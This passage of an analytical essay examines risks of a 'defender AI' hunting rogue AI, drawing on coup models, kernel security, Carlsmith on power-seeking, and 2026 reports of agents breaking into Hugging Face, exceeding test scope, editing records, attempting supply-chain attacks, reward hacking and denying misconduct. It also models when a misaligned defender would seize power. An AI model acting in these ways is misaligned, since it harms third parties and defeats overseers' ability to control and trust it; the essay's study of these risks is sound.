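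Something similar happened on American financial markets on 6 May 2010, in the "flash crash". According to the joint report by the two main market regulators, an investment fund used an automated program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program sold at a rate based on recent trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them, often to each other. This raised the volume, so the fund's program sold faster. In one 14-second period, the high-frequency traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. The Dow Jones index fell by about 9% during the day, then recovered most of the loss within minutes.

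Some people don't accept the regulators' emphasis on the fund. American prosecutors later charged a British trader, Navinder Sarao, with contributing to the crash by placing large orders that he intended to cancel. He pleaded guilty to fraud and to placing fake orders. If his orders contributed to the crash, it is an even closer parallel, because a rogue AI could try to make two defenders fight each other by feeding them false signals.

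The market recovered partly because the futures exchange automatically halted trading for five seconds, and prices began to rise soon afterwards. Stock exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices. An exchange can intervene like this because every trade passes through it and all the traders accept its rules. No equivalent body exists for two countries' defenders, and security competition between states would make it hard to create one.

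An agency can still build a pause into its own system, for example by forbidding its defender to respond to another automated system with anything stronger than isolation until an officer has reviewed the exchange. The delay would do little harm if the other side is also only isolating machines, but a lot if it is a rogue AI whose copies double every ten minutes, and the defender may at first be unable to tell which it is facing.

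## Broad authority: what privileged access and the study of armies show

An approval rule limits when a defender AI may act. The agency also has to decide where the defender may look and what it may change. It will face steady pressure to give the defender access to everything, since a rogue copy could hide on any server the defender can't inspect. Companies have faced the same problem with ordinary security software, which has had very broad access to their computers for decades.

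### Security software in the kernel

The kernel is the core of an operating system and controls the memory, the hardware and every running program. Ordinary programs run outside it, in "user mode", and can access only what the kernel allows. Microsoft's *Windows Security best practices for integrating and managing security tools* (2024) explains why security companies put part of their software inside the kernel. There, the software can monitor and block every program that starts and every file that changes, load before malicious software that starts with the machine, and process heavy network traffic faster. It is also hard to switch off, even for an attacker or a dishonest employee with administrator rights. The same protection would help a misaligned defender AI resist its operators.

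The faulty CrowdStrike update of July 2024 affected software that runs in the kernel. This software compares what is happening on a computer with patterns of attack that CrowdStrike sends out over the internet. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a type of pattern that had 21 fields, when the software supplied only 20 values to compare with them. Nobody noticed for months because the tests and the first patterns accepted anything in the 21st field, so the software never looked for a value there. On 19 July, a new pattern required a particular value in that field. The software tried to read the missing value and ran past the end of its list in memory. Windows can close an ordinary program that does this and carry on, but in the kernel the same mistake crashes the whole machine.

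Haste made the damage worse. CrowdStrike sends its patterns as data so that it can respond to new attacks without changing the program. Microsoft's certification scheme tests each new version of the program, but new patterns reach customers between versions. CrowdStrike also did not try the new patterns on a small group of customers first. It has since introduced staged releases and lets customers choose when to receive new patterns. An agency fighting a copy that changes its methods every hour would be tempted to skip the same precautions.

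The update reached less than 1% of Windows machines, according to Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024), but those machines belonged to organisations that run many critical services. The trade publication CIO Dive puts the losses at more than $5 billion for Fortune 500 companies alone. Organisations with a lot to lose from an attack are the most likely to buy strong protection, so they are also the most exposed to its faults.

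Like the Patriot losses, the outage shows what errors can do. It was also unusually visible, because the computers stopped working and their owners soon knew which company was responsible. A misaligned defender AI running in the kernel could read and alter data on those machines while they appeared to work normally.

### Least privilege and unknown threats

A security team applies least privilege to a payroll program by listing the records the program reads, the actions it takes, the machines it runs on and the hours when it needs access, then blocking everything else. The rule applies to people too. Microsoft advises companies to have staff work from standard accounts and use higher privileges only when necessary.

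Security software can follow the rule up to a point. Microsoft recommends putting only a small sensor in the kernel, to collect data and block what it must, and running the rest in user mode, where a crash does little harm. That includes interpreting new content, which is where CrowdStrike's program failed. Microsoft's *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (June 2025) announced a trial platform that would let selected security companies start building products to run outside the kernel.

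CIO Dive describes the project as in its early stages and possibly years from showing results. Pavel Yosifovich, an expert on the design of Windows, told the publication that a program in the kernel can stop a malicious program before it does anything, while one in user mode learns of it only afterwards, which may be too late. Jeff Tang, a security consultant, added that malware and a security program running at the same level have the same opportunity to stop each other. Yosifovich considers it "almost impossible" to leave the kernel entirely without major redesign or weaker protection. A representative of the security company ESET said the most likely outcome is a mixture of kernel and user mode.

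The agency could copy Microsoft's recommended design. Each server would run a small, well-tested sensor that collects an agreed set of data and can isolate the machine. The defender AI would run elsewhere and send requests to the sensor from a short list. Even a misaligned defender could make only those requests, unless it found a flaw in the sensor.

But whoever writes the list has to know what the job involves. The payroll team does, whereas the agency is looking for an AI that may behave in ways nobody has seen. If the copy splits up its weights and hides the pieces inside video files, the defender needs to read video files, which nobody would have thought to put on the list. Each such surprise is a good reason to widen the defender's access, and after the emergency nobody has an equally urgent reason to narrow it again. The agency could make every extension expire after a week, though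 an officer worried about missing something will probably renew it.

Some owners can avoid the difficulty by listing safe programs instead of dangerous ones. Microsoft recommends that companies allow only approved programs to run and claims that a well-designed policy can prevent nearly all malware. A hospital that uses forty known programs could keep out an unknown AI this way without owning a system that can recognise one. A cloud company, such as the one whose server holds the copy in Finland, can't do the same for its customers because they rent servers to run programs of their own choosing.

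### "Stop hostile AI"

The agency also has to tell the defender what its job is. The shortest instruction, "stop hostile AI", leaves the defender to decide what counts as hostile. Every more precise instruction still leaves a gap.

| The defender isolates any server running | What the defender has to decide | What could escape |
|---|---|---|
| A file identical to the missing weights | Nothing | A copy that has altered its weights |
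| The escaped model or a modified version of it | How much modification is too much | A new AI that one of the copies has trained |
| An AI that no person or organisation controls | What counts as control | A copy that pays somebody to pose as its owner |
| A hostile AI | What counts as hostile | Nothing, in principle |

A well-meaning defender told only to stop hostile AI might isolate another country's defender. It might also isolate the AI that auditors use to test it, because that AI attacks it every day. It might even decide that an officer who tries to switch it off during an attack is helping the enemy. None of these readings of the instruction is absurd, and the agency might not discover which one the defender had adopted until a case came up.

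A vague instruction also makes misalignment harder to notice. If the defender may isolate only servers with an exact match, anybody who checks an isolated server can see whether the defender broke the rule. But if its job is to stop hostile AI, a defender that wants to keep servers for itself can justify each seizure by saying it judged that hostile AI was involved. Its overseers would then have to argue about whether that judgement was reasonable, often using data the defender selected.

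Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a study of how a small group could use AI to seize power, gives an example in which officials hurry to replace soldiers with robots as tension with a rival rises. They train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, without making clear which comes first if they conflict. As a result, the robots obey illegal orders in some circumstances, even though nobody wrote a rule telling them to.

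People often work under vague instructions without disaster. A police officer whose job is to keep the peace relies on training and custom, and knows that a court may review the result. The agency can adopt part of this approach by giving the defender a broad instruction about what to investigate and a precise one about what to isolate. The agency's officers would extend the precise instruction as they learned more about the copies, but it would always lag somewhat behind a copy that kept changing.

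### Armies that can overthrow the states they protect

Governments have had a similar problem with armies for much longer. The question "Who guards the guardians?" is almost two thousand years old, as Ro notes in *The 'Second Image' and Contemporary Civil-Military Relations* (2025). In 1996, the political scientist Peter Feaver set out a modern version, which he called the civil-military problematique. A society that fears its enemies creates an army for protection, and then has reason to fear the army. Feaver worried about coups, but also that an army could drain a country's resources or drag it into wars. A defender AI could similarly demand ever more computing power or fight other countries' defender AIs.

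McMahon and Slantchev (2015), in *The Guardianship Dilemma*, cite a finding that coups caused more than two-thirds of unconstitutional changes of leader in dictatorships between 1945 and 2002. The conventional reasoning is that a worse outside threat calls for a stronger army, and that a stronger army is more likely to seize power. The argument about defender AI is similar. McMahon and Slantchev think the conventional reasoning does not account for the outside threat that an army must itself face after overthrowing the government.

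Their model has two players, a ruler and a general. The game goes like this:

1. The ruler chooses a general and gives him resources, which she has to pay for. The general's competence multiplied by his resources is the army's strength, S.
2. The general either stays loyal or attempts a coup. The ruler's own guards have a strength of 1, so a coup succeeds with probability S/(S + 1).
3. An outside threat of strength T arrives. If the general is still there, he defeats it with probability S/(S + T). If his coup failed, the ruler has to face it without him.

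Holding power at the end is worth 1 to either player, and losing everything is worth 0. For the general, serving a ruler who survives is worth b, a number between 0 and 1 that is higher if he belongs to a privileged group. A coup costs him c whether or not it succeeds. On average, then:

- loyalty is worth b × S/(S + T)
- a coup is worth S/(S + 1) × S/(S + T) − c

The table shows this calculation for two armies and two threats, using b = 0.25 and c = 0.3, the values McMahon and Slantchev use in their graphs.

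| Army's strength | Outside threat | Chance that the army defeats the threat | Value of loyalty | Value of a coup | General's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 67% | 0.17 | 0.14 | Loyal |
| 2 | 4 | 33% | 0.08 | −0.08 | Loyal |
| 4 | 1 | 80% | 0.20 | 0.34 | Coup |
| 4 | 4 | 50% | 0.13 | 0.10 | Loyal |

The stronger army rebels when the threat is weak but stays loyal when it is strong. A coup against the same ruler is just as likely to succeed in both cases, but under a strong threat the general would have only an even chance of keeping what he seized.

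If the ruler knows how large the threat is, she can always avoid a coup by choosing the right amount of resources. With the same values and a general 16 times as competent as she is, a ruler facing a threat of 1 would want an army of strength 3, but the general would stay loyal only up to about 2.2. If the threat were 4, she would want a strength of 4, and the general would stay loyal up to about 4.5. She can therefore safely have a bigger army when the threat is greater, but against moderate threats her army is weaker than she would like.

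The problem arises when only the general knows the size of the threat. If the ruler is fairly sure it is small, she builds a small army, which is loyal but may be far too weak if she is wrong. If she is fairly sure it is large, she builds a stronger army, and the general rebels if the threat turns out to be small. McMahon and Slantchev conclude that uncertainty about the threat raises the danger of a coup, and that overestimating the threat is the most dangerous mistake a ruler can make.

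A general who wants a bigger army has a reason to exaggerate threats. Rulers know this and may distrust even an honest warning, so many set up a second intelligence service to check the first.

The real-world evidence for the model is suggestive at best. McMahon and Slantchev point to two other studies in which coups were less likely during wars and international crises, as their model predicts. But those studies give other explanations, for example that an army at war has fewer opportunities to plot. McMahon and Slantchev also admit that disagreement about a threat, the most important variable in their model, is hard to measure directly.

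Paine, in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma*, argues that armies can also be disloyal by standing aside while rebels or protesters bring down the ruler. A competent army often survives a change of regime, so it has little reason to risk itself for the ruler. If so, an outside threat makes an army loyal only when the army expects to suffer if the ruler falls.

### Rival forces as a counterweight

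Many rulers protect themselves from the army by keeping other armed forces outside its command, such as a presidential guard or a militarised police force. Political scientists call this counterbalancing. Erica De Bruin studied it in *How to Prevent Coups d'État* (2020), using data on security forces in 110 countries over about fifty years. She found that coups are less likely to succeed against rulers who counterbalance, according to Duck of Minerva's *6+1 Questions about How to Prevent Coups D’état*. But soldiers resent a rival force, which can provoke them to attempt a coup. If the rival force fights back, a failed coup can grow into a civil war.

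McMahon and Slantchev, however, cite a 2012 study by the political scientist Jonathan Powell, which found that such measures reduce both the risk of a coup attempt and its chance of success. The two findings are hard to compare because Powell studied a broader set of precautions, including domestic surveillance. Rulers also tend to counterbalance when they already fear a coup. That would make counterbalancing look less effective than it is, since it would be most common where coups were already likely.

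For a defender AI, the equivalent would be to divide its powers among several AI systems. De Bruin's findings are a reason to expect that this would make a takeover harder, but also that armed rivals may fight each other. However, her evidence comes from forces of people who knew they were rivals, and several copies of one model might not treat each other as rivals.

### How far a defender AI resembles an army

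The agency will normally be close to the model's dangerous case, because the defender AI will usually know more about the threat than its overseers do. If the defender reports a million copies of a hostile AI when there are ten, the agency may grant it powers that would be reasonable against a million. A second intelligence service, the old remedy for rulers, would help the agency too. This could be a separate team that searches a random sample of servers without using the defender.

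Loyalty that depends on an outside threat ends when the threat does. A misaligned defender might cooperate while rogue copies could take the servers it wants, then stop once it had removed the last copy. The danger to the agency might therefore be greatest just after a victory, when the defender still has its full wartime authority but no enemy. The agency would be wise to set a date in advance for taking that authority back.

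Paine's objection also has some force here. An army fighting a foreign invader generally expects to lose its position if the invader wins, but a misaligned defender might do quite well under a rogue AI, especially if the two came from the same base model and had similar goals. It could then ignore the rogue AI's copies or make a deal with them, and the outside threat would not keep it loyal.

Armies also have reasons to be loyal that a defender AI may lack. A government can pay its officers well, promote people who share its language or religion, and imprison plotters. In the model, pay and privilege raise b, while punishment raises c. A misaligned defender might get nothing it values from the existing order, and if it has already copied itself elsewhere, it would lose little from a failed takeover. In the table, the army of strength 2 stays loyal if the threat exceeds about 0.8. If b were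 0 and c only 0.05, it would rebel unless the threat exceeded about 25. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show how much the army's loyalty depends on incentives.

The model's advice about competence is also hard to apply. McMahon and Slantchev find that a ruler should hire the most competent general available and limit his resources. They cite Saddam Hussein, who kept in their posts or promoted at least 19 of 27 senior Iraqi commanders who had served at the end of the Iran-Iraq War, although the war was over and they had shown they could fight. The equivalent for the agency would be to choose a highly capable AI and restrict its access. But an AI that is good at breaking into computers can use that skill to add to its own resources, while a general can't get more tanks just by being clever.

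A more basic limit of the comparison is that McMahon and Slantchev assume every general would take power if doing so were easy and safe. Their model can therefore help predict how a misaligned defender would behave, but not how likely a defender is to be misaligned. An AI that really wanted what its operators wanted would have no reason to consider whether it could take power easily and safely.

### When AI replaces soldiers

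A general can't carry out a coup alone. He has to recruit other officers in secret and persuade the remaining units to join him or stay in their barracks. Any of them can refuse or warn the government. McMahon and Slantchev suggest that very large armies, such as the Soviet Union's, may have stayed out of politics partly because their size made a coup hard to organise.

Forethought argues that AI could remove this obstacle. Today even a dictator depends on soldiers, civil servants and workers, so they all have some power over him. If AI systems replaced them and obeyed only one person, that person could seize power without persuading anybody. The other two risks Forethought describes are AI systems that are secretly loyal to someone who helped build them, and a few people having sole access to AI that surpasses human experts in fields such as weapons design and hacking. These scenarios assume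 AI far more capable than what existed in April 2025, when they were written.

These are human power grabs, a form of misuse rather than AI takeover. But one could lead to the other if somebody seized power with the help of AI systems that only pretended to be loyal. Forethought expects that such a coup could succeed for a while, until the systems took power for themselves.

Soldiers can refuse orders, which protects a country from an ambitious general as well as from an ambitious president. A defender AI made up of thousands of copies of one model could lack both protections. If the model had acquired the wrong goal in training, every copy would probably have it. No copy would need recruiting or be likely to warn the agency, so adding more copies would not make a takeover harder to organise.

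To restore some of what is lost, Forethought recommends that developers train AI systems to follow the law and refuse to help with a coup. It also recommends checking the systems for secret loyalties and barring any one person from directing enough military AI to stage a coup. The checks could also help against misalignment, since a secret loyalty and a misaligned goal are both hidden aims. Training a system to refuse orders is more problematic, because a misaligned system could use refusal to resist shutdown. The agency wants its defender to refuse a minister's order to read the opposition's mail but accept an order to shut down, and a misaligned defender could claim that the shutdown order was illegal.

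### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

In 2026, the US Department of Defense and Anthropic fought over who decides what a military AI may refuse to do. Anthropic allowed the armed forces to use its Claude models but ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. It enforced these limits through the contract and safeguards in the models, as Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026) reports. The department wanted the limits removed so it could use the models for any lawful purpose. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 5:01 p.m. on 27 February to agree, according to ASIS International's *Anthropic Refuses Pentagon Demand to Remove AI Security and Safety Guardrails*.

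Anthropic refused, arguing in its statement that fully autonomous weapons cannot yet be relied on to show the judgement of trained troops. It also said that it had offered to work with the department to make the weapons more reliable, and that the department had not accepted.

The department denied wanting either use that Anthropic had ruled out. DW quotes its spokesman, Sean Parnell, as saying it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. So the dispute is good evidence of the permissions the department sought, but not of how it planned to use them. There is also a reasonable case for its position, since elected lawmakers arguably have a better claim than a private company to decide what an army may do, and a commander can't renegotiate a contract in the middle of an attack.

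The government then designated Anthropic a supply chain risk and began removing Claude from the department's work. Anthropic challenged this in two courts because the government had relied on two laws. In August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, ruled against the government in one case. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington ruled for the government in the other, by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority held that the department could reasonably fear that the company might design Claude to block work the department considered authorised and necessary, though the majority did not doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions".

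The third judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought the law did not treat a contractor's honest and open enforcement of restrictions as a supply chain risk, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. Anthropic said after the ruling that it was considering further review.

Anthropic was worried about misuse and unreliable weapons, and the department about losing a tool when it needed one, so neither side's case was mainly about misalignment. But the permission the department asked for, "any lawful use", is close to the opposite of least privilege, because it is limited only by the law and allows far more than any particular task requires. A defender AI deployed on those terms could do whatever the law let its operators do, and the laws on entering foreign computers, for example, give a government a lot of discretion.

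The ruling also gives developers a commercial reason not to build refusals into military AI. Even before the ruling, Scientific American reported that OpenAI, Google and xAI had agreed to loosen their safeguards for the Pentagon's unclassified systems. A developer that wanted its defender AI to refuse certain orders, as a soldier might, would now have to persuade the customer to accept each refusal in advance.

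## Why the developer's good intentions do not make the system safe

Everyone who works on the agency's defender AI may sincerely want it to protect the public. Step 4 of the argument holds that this does not fix the goals the defender ends up with, and step 5 concludes that the risk can stay high anyway. Both steps are easier to examine if the risk is written as a product of two probabilities:

P(takeover) = P(misaligned) × P(tries and succeeds, if misaligned)

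The formula covers only takeover by the defender itself. It leaves out misuse and whatever harm from rogue AI the defender prevents.

The developer's purpose can change either factor only through how the developer trains the system, tests it and sets its permissions. If a criminal gang and a children's hospital trained the same model on the same data and gave it the same access, they would run the same risk of takeover. In practice the hospital would probably train and test more carefully, and that care would make its system safer.

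Good intentions can also raise the chance that a misaligned system takes over, because people give more access to a system they believe is on their side. Suppose an older system has a 2% chance of being misaligned and, if misaligned, a 1% chance of taking over. The overall risk of takeover is 0.02%. Better training halves the chance of misalignment to 1% in the next system, but its operators give it more access, which raises its chance of taking over if misaligned to 5%. The overall risk is now 0.05%, two and a half times as high, even though the newer system is more likely to have the right goals.

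Anthropic splits the problem similarly in its risk update for Mythos Preview. For a model to cause harm, it has to attempt a harmful action and succeed, so the company assesses alignment separately from monitoring and security. It counts the decision to try under alignment, while the formula above includes it with power in the second factor. Both choices are reasonable, but a misaligned system will often decide whether to try based on how likely it is to succeed.

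### When a misaligned system would try to seize power

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in an essay from his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, sets out what has to be true of an AI before it seeks power in the way people fear. He sorts the conditions into three groups:

1. **Agency.** The system makes plans, chooses between them by some criterion and carries out the one it chose. Its search also has to include a plan for gaining power.
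2. **Motivation.** The system cares at least a little about causing some outcome in the world, over a long enough period to gain power and then use it.
3. **Incentive.** All things considered, seeking power looks better to the system than its best alternative.

A defender AI would probably meet the first two conditions. It has to plan to hunt an intelligent opponent, and it has to understand how an AI might gain power in order to stop one. Whether it meets the time condition depends more on the job. Carlsmith notes that an agent that must finish a coding task in ten minutes may not have time to hack into extra computers, even if they would be useful. A defender with a standing mission to keep rogue AI off the world's networks has years to do so. Carlsmith sees no strong commercial reason to build systems that plan over unlimited periods, but he warns that a system could come to care about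 the unlimited future without anyone intending it.

Carlsmith thinks people neglect the third group. They often conclude that an AI would seek power because power is useful for almost any goal, but power is also useful to most employees, and few of them rob the company. He says that whether a system seeks power depends on how much it values the power ("ambition"), how much it dislikes what it would have to do to get it ("inhibition"), how much it dislikes trying and failing ("failure aversion"), how satisfied it would be if it behaved, and how likely it is to succeed.

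An example with invented numbers shows how these combine. Suppose a misaligned defender values doing its job at 2, holding power at 10, and a failed attempt to take power at −10. Lying to its officers along the way subtracts 2, whether or not the attempt works. If the chance of success is p, an attempt is worth 10p − 10(1 − p) − 2, which is more than the 2 from doing its job only if p is above 70%.

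| Change to the example | Chance of success above which the defender would try |
|---|---|
| None | 70% |
| It no longer minds lying to its officers | 60% |
| Backup copies reduce the cost of failure to 2 | 50% |
| Both of these | 33% |
| It minds lying to its officers very much (a cost of 9) | It would never try |

Defence work could change several of these numbers in ways that make an attempt more likely. Wide access raises the chance of success. Backup copies that protect the defender from an enemy also mean it loses less if it fails. And if the agency trains the defender to break into machines and trick its opponents, the defender may become less averse to such acts. Nobody can measure these quantities in a real system, so the agency can't use the table to determine whether its own defender would try.

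The last row is the hopeful one, because a system that strongly dislikes deceiving its overseers might behave well even if some of its goals are wrong and it would probably get away with a takeover. Carlsmith distinguishes "motivation control", which shapes what an AI wants, from "option control", which shapes what it can do. He criticizes discussions of alignment for dwelling on extremes, such as an AI that anyone could trust with unlimited power, or safeguards that would hold whatever the AI wanted. Societies prevent crime both by making it difficult and by teaching children that it is wrong. An agency can also combine the two kinds of control, but the more options a defender needs for its work, the more the agency has to rely on motivation.

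The mixture stops working if an AI can take over very easily and by many different routes. The risk of failure then hardly deters it, and it can probably find a route that avoids whatever it dislikes doing, so it only has to see some advantage in having taken over. Carlsmith finds it worryingly plausible that a superintelligent system could be in this position, but he thinks people may well be able to prevent it. He is more pessimistic about a broader situation, in which humanity keeps its power only because AI systems choose not to seize it or because active efforts restrain them. A strong defender would be one of those active efforts, but people would also depend on it choosing not to seize power itself.

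### The best-aligned model and the greatest risk

Anthropic's April 2026 description of a real model, Mythos Preview, resembles the example of the two systems. According to a passage from the model's system card, reprinted in Anthropic's risk update, Mythos Preview was the best-aligned model the company had released "on essentially every dimension we can measure", yet it probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any of them.

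Anthropic compares Mythos Preview to a mountain guide. An experienced guide may put clients in more danger than a careless beginner, because people hire the experienced guide for harder climbs and such a guide can get them to the most dangerous parts of the mountain. Mythos Preview was far better than earlier models at research and engineering. Staff found it reliable, so they used it widely, often with more access and fewer human checks. It rarely went wrong, but when it did, it could do more harm. Anthropic still put the overall risk at "very low, but higher than for previous models".

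Anthropic found no sign that Claude Mythos Preview had a hidden goal of its own, but it was worried by how the model behaved when something stood in its way. In one example from the *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, a researcher asked an early version to stop a single test. The model stopped every similar test that anyone in the company was running, despite specific warnings to be careful. The system card calls such behaviour "reckless", but explains in a footnote that the word implies nothing about the model's internal reasoning. The model was usually open about what it had done. According to Anthropic, it was dishonest about such actions or tried to make them harder to notice in fewer than two in a million of its outputs.

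The second factor was less reassuring. Anthropic examined six paths to serious harm and thought the model might be able to perform every task in them if nobody watched and it could keep trying. One path was for the model to set up an unauthorised copy of itself inside the company. Anthropic considered the model's apparent unwillingness to do this only a weak protection, partly because an early workaround might lead to it by accident. Anthropic relied more on evidence that the model was bad at hiding what it was doing. In one test, Mythos Preview completed a hidden side task unnoticed in about 3.8% of the cases with long written reasoning, while earlier models had almost never done so.

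All of this is Anthropic's judgement of its own product, and the company claims only moderate confidence in it. It also admits to errors, including a technical fault that let the program that scores the model see the model's private reasoning in about 8% of training episodes. Anthropic tries to avoid this because a model whose reasoning is visible to the scoring program could learn to leave out its real reasons. The fault was unintentional, and it had also affected two earlier models.

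The company's good intentions did have some effect. When early users reported reckless behaviour, its developers added training exercises that penalised the model for expanding its own permissions or the scope of its task. All the severe incidents the company reports involved versions of the model that predate its most effective training changes.

Anthropic also took a precaution that an agency might be unable to copy. It searched its training exercises for two features that could encourage the model to seek power: goals that reach far beyond the immediate task, and situations in which gaining resources or influence would help the model score well. It found no exercises that worried it. But an exercise in hunting rogue copies across a large network would almost necessarily have both features, because the goal is broad and every additional machine the defender controls makes the hunt easier.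 Anthropic notes that rewarding long-range planning could in theory lead to power-seeking even if developers only reward harmless outcomes. The developer's good purpose could therefore increase the first factor, because it calls for training that a developer of office software would have no reason to use.

### Agents that exceeded their scope in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of their hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published its findings in August as *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* The roughly 1,200 agents were each supposed to be isolated, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unapproved board, and about 700 joined the attack. METR concluded that their main motive seemed to be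 to understand how the test's scoring worked.

Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that attacks the company's models to find dangers, called this "the first true AI safety incident". To analyse the attack, Hugging Face then turned to a Chinese model that anyone can download, because the safeguards on American models had hindered its work. The agency can expect similar trouble if it builds a defender that refuses too readily.

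The incident at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), in which an agent invented people to pressure a software maintainer, happened in the same month. AISI ran its challenge 122 times with seven models and found 19 actions outside the test's scope, in ten of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them across its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Much of the behaviour came from one long effort by a single Mythos 5 agent. When somebody publicly challenged its code, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. An agent also left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used what it had left behind.

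AISI attributes the actions to the agents' persistence with a hard task. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the challenge without going outside the intended scope. But other agents behaved the same way when they had everything they needed. According to OpenAI, the instructions listed the networks the agents could attack and named several systems that were off limits, but did not explain how the agents could use the open internet. AISI says it had not been clear before that models with alignment training needed to be told this. Its staff did not want an attack on a real project, but they did not fully convey this to the agents.

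In its system card for Mythos 5, Anthropic had rated the model only slightly behind Mythos Preview on alignment and ahead of almost all the company's earlier models. When it released Mythos 5.1, Anthropic cited "increased uncertainty" after the incidents in cyber tests. So a good result in a developer's own alignment tests is fairly weak evidence of what a model will do on a hard hacking task.

AISI later tested an early version of GPT-6 Astra in a full simulation, with OpenAI's misuse filters turned off. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which tampers with software that other people will install, in 29.2% of runs. Nobody had asked for these attacks, and the targets were outside Astra's scope. GPT-5.6 Sol did the same in 6.3% of runs. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against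 Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, an account by the security company Socket of the outside tests that OpenAI published, adds that Astra sometimes asked for permission and then continued without getting it.

Yet OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra is significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take misaligned and potentially destructive actions in browsing and office work. Both findings may be right, because a model can be more careful in office work and still go too far in a hacking exercise. The 29.2% is also a rate of completed attacks, so it depends on both willingness and skill. The results would have been almost the same as those reported if both models had started an attack in 40% of runs, and Astra had finished 73% of its attacks while Sol finished 16%. An agency would need to know whether the difference came from willingness or skill, since more training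 might reduce the willingness, but the agency is paying for the skill.

None of these cases is good evidence that an AI had a settled aim of taking power. The agents broke rules to finish a task or to score well, which is also the pattern Anthropic found in Mythos Preview. Bruce Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls this "genie behavior" when describing the AISI runs. AISI saw no agent try to break out of its test environment or attack the institute's own systems. In Carlsmith's terms, the agents could plan and considered forbidden options, but they showed no ambition that outlasted the task.

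The cases show that a capable system may ignore its operators' wishes even without a grand aim. A defender AI would constantly face hard tasks. If its job is to remove every copy of the AI it is fighting by morning, an officer who refuses to approve a break-in or wants to switch the defender off is an obstacle to the task. Anthropic admits that an extreme workaround could leave a permanent security hole, or a copy of the model running where nobody monitors it.

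Rare failures also add up when a system runs many missions. AISI found that every model it tested on cyber tasks sometimes tried to cheat, meaning it took an action that was out of scope or explicitly forbidden. Axios reports rates of 12.6% of runs for GPT-5.6 Sol and 7.8% for Mythos Preview. When asked afterwards, the models often failed to admit what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Even if an agency reduced the lower rate a hundredfold, it would still have five or six violations a week at a thousand missions a day, though most would probably be trivial.

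OpenAI's *Path to Astra* lists malicious users and unauthorised action by the model as separate routes to severe harm, each of which needs its own safeguards. Vetting users addresses only the risk of malicious use.

### When the purpose is part of the training

Experiments on emergent misalignment provide good evidence that purpose can affect a system's goals. Emergent misalignment occurs when training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it misbehave much more widely.

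In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for coding help and the assistant supplies code with security flaws without mentioning them. The trained model then gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code. For example, it praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that the effect did not appear when the training code was secure, or when users had asked for equally insecure code to use in teaching.

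The same insecure answers produced a badly behaved model or a well-behaved one, depending on the reason given for them. Betley and colleagues suggested that a model can make sense of the teaching examples without supposing that the assistant is malicious. This counts against any version of step 4 in which purpose has no effect on goals. But the purpose that mattered was stated in the users' messages, where training could act on it. The researchers meant no harm in either experiment, and their good intentions did not prevent the first model from behaving badly.

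Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found something similar in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the task, such as by tricking the program that marks the answers. Once their model had learned to do this, it also reasoned about harmful goals and tried to sabotage code for safety research in 12% of cases. The researchers then repeated the training with an added instruction that permitted reward hacking. The model still hacked more than 99% of the time, but its misalignment fell by 75–90%. Anthropic used this method, called inoculation prompting, as a backup precaution when it trained Mythos Preview.

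In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) repeated the experiment with Llama 3.3, a model that anyone can download. They gave it 103 programming problems whose tests were deliberately wrong, so that it could score well only by cheating. They then measured its misalignment in simulated situations. In one, it could use blackmail to stop its company from buying a system that would monitor the model. In another, it could frame a colleague to gain more influence.

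They also tried to convey a good purpose in another way. Before training the model on rigged problems, they trained it on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented reward hacking as a way for developers to find and patch flaws. An agency would give a similar reason for teaching a defender to attack.

| How the model learned to cheat | Misalignment score afterwards |
|---|---|
| With no justification | 0.25 to 0.36 |
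| With an instruction that cheating was acceptable | About the same as models that never cheated |
| After the documents about finding and patching flaws | 0.37 to 0.55 |

The instruction worked, but the documents backfired. Before it learned to cheat, the model trained on the documents seemed to accept their message. Its answers described reward hacking favorably, even when questioners argued against that view. Jose and Stastny suspect that the documents strengthened the model's existing link between reward hacking and misalignment. The method worked as planned when they used documents to create a new link, between reward hacking and certain ethical views.

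This result is a problem for an agency that hopes to teach its defender a mission. The defender might explain the mission fluently and endorse it when questioned, but its training in attack could still make it misaligned. The evidence for the instruction is also mixed. Jose and Stastny cite another 2026 replication, by Golechha and colleagues, which found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompting in the models it tested.

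### Training a defender to attack and deceive

An agency could apply the more successful method by stating in every training exercise that the attack is authorised and meant to protect people. The safety of this approach depends partly on whether this statement removes the misalignment or only hides it.

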